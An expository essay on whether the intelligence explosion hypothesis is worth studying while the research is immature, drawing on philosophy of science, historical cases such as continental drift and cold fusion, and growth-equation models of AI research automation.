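# The intelligence explosion as an open scientific problem: is it worth pursuing while the research is immature?

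## What an intelligence explosion is and how it became a research question

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster, until advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, introduced the term in the 1960s. For decades, mostly futurists and a few philosophers discussed the idea, but AI researchers now do too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They think an explosion is possible, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

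### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

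Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) contains an earlier version of the argument with more practical detail. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By "explosive" Good meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, and he guessed it would come in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would still transform scientific research and trading, translate languages, and write music and poetry, though gifted people would find most of that work uninspired, and any explosion in science would have to come mainly from specially bred humans. He thought it "odds on"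 that no ceiling exists, so his "unquestionably" applies only to the step from the machine to the explosion, not to whether anyone could build the machine.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the repeated step that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on. If humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, the second is more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning then applies to each later machine.

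This reasoning leaves out the size of the steps. Suppose the first machine beats its makers by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each successor improves on its predecessor by half as much as the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but none gets more than 20 points ahead of the original makers. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly from one generation to the next.

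An intelligence explosion also needs each generation to follow quickly from the last. Chalmers treats speed separately, because a machine that thinks as its makers do, only faster, is no more intelligent in his sense. In theory, speed could grow explosively by itself. If designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process well before then.

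### Four things that people confuse with it

The oldest of these confusions is with faster economic growth, and the word "singularity" has made it worse. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the word in use, including the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which machines replace human workers and output doubles every few months. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that nothing in Hanson's model is smarter than an existing human or able to invent something smarter; the economy just gains many more workers. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who brought "singularity" into wide use, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches". An intelligence explosion could also happen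 without much faster growth. Chan and colleagues grant that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general by much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If an intelligence explosion happened, this process would be its mechanism. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for any division of the work, from humans doing nearly all of it to AI doing all of it, and whether the gains explode, only speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats an explosion as a possible outcome of the process. The process can involve more than a single program that rewrites its own code. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through AI agents, human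 researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making more.

Automation of AI research is the share of that work which AI does itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with researchers, policy experts and forecasters. The participants reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or plateau if AI took over more and more of the research. The report also found that some observers generally saw the start of Good's loop, while others saw a change about as important as the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. A rising share is consistent with both views. The share can approach 100% without progress speeding up, because a laboratory where AI writes every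 line of code may still wait months for a training run to finish, or find that each new idea takes more effort than the last.

Superintelligence is a level of ability at which AI greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Chalmers's threshold was a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. An intelligence explosion is one route to superintelligence. Decades of ordinary research might be another, and an explosion could stall before reaching that level.

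Most recent work is about a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because an improved AI system can return to research almost at once, whereas chip factories take years to build. The main doubt about it concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and to carry out experiments.

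### The Chicago pile

Whether gains hold up from one generation to the next depends on a multiplication factor, which Yudkowsky illustrated with an example from nuclear physics. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made critical fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which either split other atoms or escape. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The number of neutrons shrinks with each generation if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

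The team controlled the reaction with a neutron-absorbing rod, which they pulled out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

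The value of k in the pile was 1.0006. The reaction stayed slow enough to manage because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, which come from the fission itself, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

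Fermi knew enough about neutrons and uranium to calculate beforehand roughly where the threshold was. If he had relied on the graph of past neutron levels, he would have expected them to level off again. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI system's ability responds to more resources or better algorithms, so he asks a cruder question than Fermi's, which is whether AI that works on AI can go critical at all. His k stands for the return on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much further improvement each improvement produces when it is put back into AI research. He sketches three cases.

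If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that spends work *w* on improving itself gains only log(*w*). Reinvesting that gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly more. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915. Engineers might build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies accomplish only a little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone.

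If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding. In this scenario, AI joins the economy gradually, no single system contributes more than a small fraction of total progress, and growth speeds up until the economy doubles in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.

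An intelligence explosion proper happens when k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, as they do with prompt neutrons. The argument for this case starts from human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in brainpower. Humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, and by the time those improvements ran out, it would be capable enough to invent new manufacturing technology and build faster processors.

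Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, but the nuclear pile does not support that expectation, and he does not claim it does. He writes in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended", since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because an AI seeking more resources might well work around an obstacle, whereas the pile's bricks do not push the control rod back out. And he warns that the three cases are points on a spectrum that reduces several independent questions to one number.

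The number is still useful. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a counterpart of k, the ratio of how strongly better AI speeds up AI research to how quickly the research gets harder. In his model, money, compute and human effort can produce rapid progress even when the ratio is below 1, much as the neutron level rose after each of Fermi's early pulls. When the ratio is above 1, progress may still look ordinary for some time. If he is right, researchers cannot tell which of the three cases applies from the speed of AI progress alone.

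### From speculation to open problem

For 45 years after Good's paper, hardly anyone tried to answer the question. Chalmers observed in 2010 that academics had largely failed to appreciate the article at the time, and that people had since discussed the idea on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. He suspected its speculative flavour had put scholars off.

Sandberg surveyed the mathematical work in the same year and found many models in which even slightly increasing returns produced radical growth. But these models described economies, populations and technology at large, and he reported a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He considered this perhaps the most important problem in the area and also the hardest, because solving it seemed to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least putting bounds on their abilities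 and growth. Historical data offered little help. Long series on population or output can show whether a process already under way is speeding up, but an intelligence explosion would begin with machines that did not yet exist. Some of the curve-fitting was also weak, and one formula for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thought rested on five data points. Sandberg also noted that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one.

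In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky posed an explicit open problem, whether reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improvement can bring sustained returns. He proposed a programme for stating the rival views as growth curves and checking them against history. Applicants needed mathematical economics and statistics but no prior knowledge of the literature, because the field was small enough that they could skim the few earlier debates and talk to the few people who had taken part. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the report. The institute was hardly neutral, since its work on keeping self-improving AI safe took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously from the outset. But Yudkowsky asked researchers to guard against bias in every direction, including a bias towards finding the matter uncertain.

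The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Ord notes that recent models mostly track the efficiency of AI software, so the explosion they describe is in the amount of AI labour rather than its intelligence. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Hanson. The topic has gained some academic standing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, but adds that many researchers reject the whole idea.

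The question is no longer remote, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and, as Chan and colleagues report, complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Recursive self-improvement, in Ord's broad sense of the term, has already begun, but nobody has established where it leads.

The intelligence explosion hypothesis raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether it is worth studying, and whether governments, companies or other researchers may plan as though it were settled. Whether it is true depends on how AI research responds to better AI. Whether it is worth studying also depends on how valuable an answer would be and the chance of getting one. A person can support studying the hypothesis while remaining undecided about its truth and opposing plans that treat it as settled. Many participants at the Georgetown workshop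 held a similar position. Toner and colleagues record wide disagreement about how likely an explosion is, but broad agreement that it is possible and that preparations should start.

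## Believing a hypothesis, studying it and acting on it

Someone can want to study the intelligence explosion while doubting that one will happen, and philosophers of science treat this combination as ordinary. Larry Laudan gave the two attitudes their usual names, acceptance and pursuit, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means testing it, developing it or applying it to new cases, which a scientist can do without believing it. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, describes acceptance as an attitude and pursuit as a practical activity.

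Some nineteenth-century chemists who worked on John Dalton's atomic theory said they did not accept it as true and regarded it as a "useful ladder". Niels Bohr was just as cautious about his own model of the atom. In three papers of 1913 he proposed that electrons keep to certain stable orbits and give off radiation only when they jump between them, which contradicted the electrodynamics of the time. He used this idea to derive a formula for the light hydrogen emits, which resembled the one found by experiment. He did not claim the model was correct or even probable, and that November he told a colleague he had stopped speculating and was waiting for experimental results. But he clearly wanted other physicists to work on the model.

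Acceptance has weaker and stronger forms. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, notes a long dispute over whether accepting a theory means believing that it is approximately true. Nyrup uses "acceptance" broadly enough to include relying on a model for a practical purpose. In this sense, a government that builds its budget around an intelligence explosion has accepted the hypothesis for budgeting, whatever its ministers believe.

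Acting on a possibility does not always require accepting it. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, quote the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where staff tolerate many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. How much evidence an action needs depends on how much effort and money it takes and on which mistake would be worse. A precaution that wastes little if the hypothesis turns out false needs little evidence, while a plan that fails badly unless the hypothesis is true needs something close to acceptance.

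### What makes a hypothesis worth studying

Around 1900, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out how researchers should choose which hypotheses to test, and later writers still build on his answer. He wrote that there are far more hypotheses than anyone can check, and that testing one uses money, time and energy that could have gone to another. A physicist with a strange result, for example, might wonder whether the planets caused it, or some mystical word that the dowager empress of China had pronounced. Peirce argued that researchers should choose the work that adds most to knowledge for the resources it uses, and he called this the economy of research.

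For Peirce, a hypothesis's probability affects only indirectly whether it is worth testing. He would have told a man who said he could turn lead into gold, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold". But he thought that even an improbable hypothesis could deserve an early test if the test was quick, because ruling it out lets researchers move on to others. He held that the best hypothesis to take up was "the one which can be the most readily refuted if it is false". Nyrup finds a similar idea in Karl Popper. The claim that all planets move in circles is less probable than the claim that they move in ellipses, since every circle is an ellipse, but it is easier to refute. An astronomer may therefore do better to test the claim about circles, even though the claim about ellipses is the safer bet.

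Philosophers have since proposed a range of criteria, which Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, survey. Laudan's own was the rate at which a theory solves problems, and others look to its fertility or to how coherent it could become. Duerr and Fischer would have competent scientists weigh the virtues that an idea might come to have, such as explanatory power, and they don't expect this to reduce to a calculation. Taken together with Peirce's economics, the proposals come down to roughly five considerations:

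- testability, meaning that researchers can learn whether the hypothesis is true with methods they have or could build;
- promise, meaning signs that more work would bring explanations or predictions that the hypothesis has not yet produced;
- cost, including harm done along the way;
- importance if true, for science or for everybody else;
- the lack of better rivals on which the same effort would be better spent.

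The probability that a hypothesis is true, its importance and the chance of settling it have to be weighed together. An unlikely hypothesis can be worth studying if it is important enough, but much less so when nobody knows how to test it. Suppose a laboratory can spend a year on one of two hypotheses. The safe one has a 50% chance of being true and would be worth 10 points if confirmed. The long shot has a 5% chance and would be worth 1,000. If a year is enough to settle either, the long shot is the better choice, with an expected value of 50 points against 5. If the year has only a one-in-twenty chance of settling the long shot, its expected value drops to 2.5 points and the safe hypothesis is the better choice.

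In the best case, researchers learn something whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson. Before its discovery in 2012, physicists could argue that the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether it found the particle or ruled it out.

Not everyone agrees that there are rules about which research to pursue. Imre Lakatos, who wrote on how research programmes rise and decline, once held that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" so long as one is honest about the risk. The philosopher Philip Quinn replied with the example of a hunter who is a poor shot. A tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but she kills her target only half the time, and a wounded tiger is dangerous. Quinn's point was that she should hunt rabbits, even if she is honest about the danger of hunting tigers.

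Whether a theory is worth pursuing also depends on who would pursue it. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, point out that a scientist can think somebody ought to work on a theory without concluding that she should. A research centre may even pass over one of its most promising theories if that theory would take the whole budget and the same money would pay for two other good ones. The lack of better rivals is therefore the weakest of the five considerations, because a community can pursue both a theory and a strong rival, even when the rival is a good reason not to accept the theory.

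### Immature fields and urgent decisions

An immature field lacks agreed measures, methods and tests with which its members could settle their disputes. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described how a science works before it has a paradigm, a shared achievement that shows its practitioners what a good problem and a good solution look like. Rival schools each start again from the foundations and gather facts without agreeing on which ones matter. Jerome Ravetz, in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), wrote of "immature and ineffective fields of inquiry", where researchers have not yet learned to avoid the pitfalls and few results last long enough for others to build on.

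Such a field has few results its members can accept, because two of them can do competent work and reach opposite conclusions without anyone being able to show which one went wrong. Much in it may still be worth pursuing. Kuhn argued that a new theory needs years of work before anyone can make a hard-headed case for it, so science would stall if researchers only worked on the theory with the best evidence. He wrote that scientists often embrace a new paradigm "in defiance of the evidence". Nyrup takes "embrace" to mean pursue rather than accept. Accepting a theory in this way would seem irrational, but pursuing it is sensible, because some people have to work on a new theory before there can be evidence for it. The work may also lead nowhere, as Ravetz's word "ineffective" suggests.

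Some decisions can't wait for a field to mature. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz classify policy problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much depends on the decision. They argue that when either is high, the usual methods of applied science and professional advice no longer work and should be replaced by what they call post-normal science. Funtowicz's *A quick guide to post-normal science* gives four conditions for it: uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions, with rising sea levels and COVID-19 as examples.

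The main change is in who checks the evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community" of specialists and everyone else with a stake in the issue. Funtowicz (2021) also describes grading information by its pedigree, using a table with a column for each phase of producing or using it and a ranked scale within each column. But Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, told the International Science Council that research on such problems is always incomplete and produces a "profusion of truths" that people can use to support whatever values they hold. Letting more people judge the evidence doesn't prevent this and might make it worse.

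Immaturity, which is a condition of a field, is easily confused with post-normality, which is a condition of a decision. The basic physics of climate is mature, yet governments still face post-normal decisions about which stretches of coast to defend. A young field with no bearing on policy is immature but raises no post-normal decisions. Where both conditions hold, decision-makers may have to use immature results, but urgency doesn't make those results more reliable. With the intelligence explosion, people also disagree about how urgent the decisions are.

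### Continental drift in the 1920s

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents broke off from a single landmass and moved apart. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, observe that little more than half a century ago this was still only a working hypothesis that few scientists thought worth attention. Geologists now accept plate tectonics, which differs a good deal from Wegener's theory but retains the idea that continents move.

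Geologists in the 1920s had good reasons not to accept Wegener's theory of continental drift. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also tried to show from repeated measurements of longitude that Greenland was moving, but the speeds he got were much too high.

The hypothesis looked far better as something to work on. It explained both why the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together and why their rocks and fossils match. The usual rival explanation for the fossils was that land bridges had once crossed the ocean and then sunk, but continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor. More accurate measurements of longitude could eventually have tested the idea, and the work was cheap. People could also do research on the missing mechanism, and by the end of the decade the British geologist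 Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow, heat-driven currents inside the Earth might carry the continents along.

Some earth scientists thought continental drift was not worth pursuing. Šešelja and the philosopher Erik Weber argued in 2012 that this judgment was irrational, although rejecting the theory as unproven was not. Their argument has to rest on what geologists knew at the time, not on Wegener's later vindication. In *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, Pellegrini (2019) distrusts the usual account, in which decisive evidence overcomes prejudice, because he thinks controversies also end through social agreement among experts. If so, the long lack of consensus is a poor guide to how strong the case for drift was at any given time.

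Šešelja and her colleagues also separate a theory from the phenomenon it is about. A geologist could reject the forces Wegener proposed to explain continental drift and still investigate whether continents move. Similarly, a critic who finds Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion unconvincing could still measure how AI research responds to better AI.

### Cold fusion and the fear of looking foolish

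Wegener's continental drift is a favourable precedent for anyone defending a neglected idea, but cold fusion is a harder test. On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by running a current through heavy water between palladium and platinum electrodes. Many groups tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. Messinger and colleagues, who retell this history, openly favour the field, and two of the three belong to a team in a US government programme that funds research on it.

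That November a panel of the US Department of Energy reported that it had found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. The panel opposed any special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for carefully focused experiments. This left room to study the claim without accepting it, but the subject became disreputable within months.

The Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger tried to work on cold fusion without first deciding whether Fleischmann and Pons were right. He took their interpretation as a working hypothesis and asked what mechanism could release nuclear energy in a metal. In August 1989 he sent *Physical Review Letters* a paper that proposed several critical experiments. By his account, the reviewers ignored the experiments and complained that "I had not proved the underlying assumptions". They had judged a research proposal as if he were claiming an established result.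 Schwinger resigned from the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal.

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this situation a reputation trap in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022). Scientists who show an open mind about a disreputable idea risk their own standing, so most stay away, and nobody listens to evidence from the rest because they are already disreputable. Price accepts that this helps to keep science stable most of the time. He thinks it becomes dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it, as with a new source of clean energy or an early warning of a catastrophe. A workshop that the centre held in 2017 included speakers who had run into the problem in their own work, on AI risk among other topics. Price suggests that a 5% chance of being real is enough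 to justify giving an idea serious attention, and he believes that cold fusion meets that threshold.

Price's critics mostly accepted the principle but thought the probability was far below 5%. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) objected that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays the process should produce, and said this alone put cold fusion in strong doubt. Price replied to critics in general that they had not looked at the many papers reporting heat that chemistry could not explain.

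His record weakens that reply. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, and he bet at long odds that Rossi or another inventor would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. By 2019 he had conceded that Rossi had not done so, and he wrote that there was evidence that Rossi had been dishonest with his US backer. A large potential benefit is a reason to examine weak evidence, but it can also make that evidence seem stronger than it is.

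Price also says that a false positive wastes only a little time and money. This is true of a single idea, but a great many ideas would be enormously valuable if true, and a rule that admits all of them brings back Peirce's flood of hypotheses. Price raises this worry but doesn't resolve it.

To my mind the most serious objection would be about testing, and the panel's co-chair, the physicist Norman Ramsey, made it in 1989.

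Even the strongest supporters of cold fusion admitted that the experiments worked only now and then, for unknown reasons. Supporters could therefore dismiss any good experiment that found nothing as one of the times the effect hadn't appeared.

The early failed replications were weak evidence against cold fusion. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a partial description of their method. One celebrated test at MIT used a single electrode, but the two had reported heat from only 10–20% of their electrodes, so the test had at least an 80% chance of failing even if they were right. Google later paid for a more careful attempt, with about 12 projects and 30 researchers. The teams reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of the effect, though they had learned useful things about metals loaded with hydrogen. Messinger and colleagues answer that these were not true replications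 either, because nobody has the full original method. They may be right, but if every failed replication can be dismissed this way, the hypothesis can't be refuted.

In 2021 ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, acknowledged that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. It then put about $10 million into eight projects to produce one experiment that other laboratories could repeat, and gave radiation detectors priority over measurements of heat. This is a sensible way to pursue an unlikely idea, because the spending is limited and a clear failure would be informative. The philosophers Penn and Bauer argue that support for a project should change over time instead of depending on a single verdict about its worth. On that view, a small programme was reasonable in 1989, and each further decade without a repeatable experiment is a reason to spend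 less.

The research on continental drift in the 1920s and on cold fusion in 1989 was too immature to justify accepting either hypothesis. Wegener's drift hypothesis was still the better one to work on, because it already connected a large body of facts and could be tested with better instruments. Cold fusion promised a greater benefit, but there was no agreement on what result would refute it. An immature field can therefore deserve more work, but it may not be worth pursuing if, for instance, none of its studies could change anyone's mind or the research itself is too dangerous.

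### Studying an explosion and trying to cause one

Šešelja and her colleagues distinguish pursuing a theory from pursuing a technology, using nuclear physics as an example. Building nuclear weapons also produced evidence for the physics, but a person can object to the weapons without objecting to the physics, as long as physicists have other ways to get their evidence. The standards also differ, because a theory has to explain things, while a technology has to be useful and manageable, with benefits that justify its dangers.

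The same distinction applies to an intelligence explosion. Researchers who want to know whether one is possible can measure how much extra effort each improvement in AI software takes, or how much faster a laboratory works with AI than without it. Their research succeeds even if they find that an explosion can't happen. A company that tries to cause one has each AI system design the next and supplies as much compute as it can. It succeeds only if the explosion happens, and by then it may be too late to make use of knowing that one is possible.

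Some experiments fall between studying the hypothesis and acting on it, such as letting an AI system improve itself for a few rounds to see whether the gains grow or shrink. Fermi's team faced a similar problem, and they measured neutrons in smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction before they built the Chicago pile, which could. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* extends the question of what is worth pursuing from theories to experiments, using future particle colliders as an example. Someone can therefore support research on the intelligence explosion and oppose a particular experiment. Studying the hypothesis can't be fully separated from acting on it, because anyone who learned exactly what an explosion requires would also have learned something about how to start one.

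Most authors on the intelligence explosion ask whether the idea is plausible or whether people should take it seriously, without using the words acceptance and pursuit. Either question could be about accepting the hypothesis or about pursuing it. The philosopher Cabrera finds the same confusion in the dispute over string theory, where both critics and defenders mix up whether the theory is justified with whether it is worth pursuing. A sceptic who argues against accepting the explosion hypothesis because the evidence is thin may think they disagree with an advocate who argues for studying it because an explosion would matter enormously, but the two arguments are compatible. Chan and colleagues, who consider an explosion possible and the evidence preliminary, are in Laudan's terms pursuing the hypothesis without accepting it.

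## The hypothesis in exact terms

Good expected machines to bring progress far faster than any science had seen, but he never said exactly what would grow, or how slow the growth would have to be to prove him wrong. Most authors now start from a growth equation. This makes the hypothesis definite enough to test, but it requires some assumptions that Good did not need.

### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of AI, or the efficiency of its software. The equation is

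dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace and has no connection with the multiplication factor k of the Chicago pile. The exponent p combines the help that better AI gives to AI research with the growing difficulty of that research as the easy discoveries run out.

When p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When p is between 0 and 1, the yearly increase grows but the percentage growth rate falls. When p is 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and the curve is a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

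Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes A would become infinite. A hyperbola might describe AI progress for a while, just as an exponential curve can describe a growing population well until overcrowding slows its growth. The asymptote is then a date by which progress must have stopped following the hyperbola because of something the equation leaves out.

Suppose k = 1, A starts at 1, and t is measured in years. A's initial growth rate is then 100% a year for any value of p. With p = 1.5, the solution is A = (1 − t/2)^−2, which goes to infinity as t approaches two years. The table compares this case with two lower values of p.

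| p | A after 1 year | A after 1.8 years | Percentage growth rate at 1.8 years | First three doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.6 | about half the initial rate | 9.9, 14.1, 19.9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | same as at the start | 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 100 | ten times the initial rate | 7.0, 5.0, 3.5 |

The accelerating curve is less than twice as high as the slowing one after one year, but almost 28 times as high less than ten months later. There is equally little warning with any hyperbola of this kind. Halfway to the asymptote, growth is only twice as fast as at the start, and it is ten times as fast only after nine-tenths of the time has passed.

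An intelligence explosion has to compress years of advances into months or less, and an exponent above 1 does not guarantee that. The growth rate rises in proportion to A^(p−1). With p = 1.5, A must grow a hundredfold before progress is ten times as fast. With p = 1.1, it must grow ten-billion-fold, and AI might run into some limit long before that. Fast progress doesn't require a high exponent either. Ord points out that if AI gave research a one-time tenfold speedup, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. A testable version of the hypothesis therefore has to include the size and duration of the acceleration as well as the sign of p − 1.

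### Where the exponent comes from

If researchers could choose p freely, the equation would only describe a curve after the fact. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, gives a reason for expecting one value over another. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work and spending time coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

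With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Since β is above 0, progress can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population.

Full automation changes this, because the workforce then grows with the technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

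dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, and this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A doubles the workforce and the research it does, but each further percentage gain takes 1.41 times as much work. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.41 with every doubling, as in the p = 1.5 row of the table.

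*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same equation, with φ in place of 1 − β, but treats research effort as a combination of labour and compute. In that version, extra AI researchers may add much less if they must share a fixed number of chips for their experiments.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, which is p here. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and most of the economic work, r is the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, and they are related by p = 1 + β(r − 1), where r is the returns. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns are 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

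The confusion is easy to miss because r and p are nearly equal when β is close to 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues as an illustration, which gives r = 1.386 and p = 1.39. Ord's version rules out a λ above 1, which would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the returns with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting faster, with an asymptote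 at eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. The returns to research effort are about 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, and p is about 1.4 and 0.4 respectively.

These calculations treat AI software as a closed system. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to an asymptote within six years. So a value of p below 1 for software alone would count against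 a software intelligence explosion, but not against one that also drew on better chips and more money.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the equation with A^p, all growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord's main theoretical contribution, in August 2026, was to show that this result depends on using a power of A and isn't true of feedback in general.

He replaces kA^p with any function f(A). Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. For an asymptote, A must also reach infinity in a finite time. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A), so the sum of these times must be finite.

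The function A log(A) meets the condition for outpacing every exponential, but not the one for an asymptote. If A starts at about 2.7 and k is 1, A reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and roughly 530 million after three. Its percentage growth rate grows 2.7-fold every year, but A remains finite at every date.

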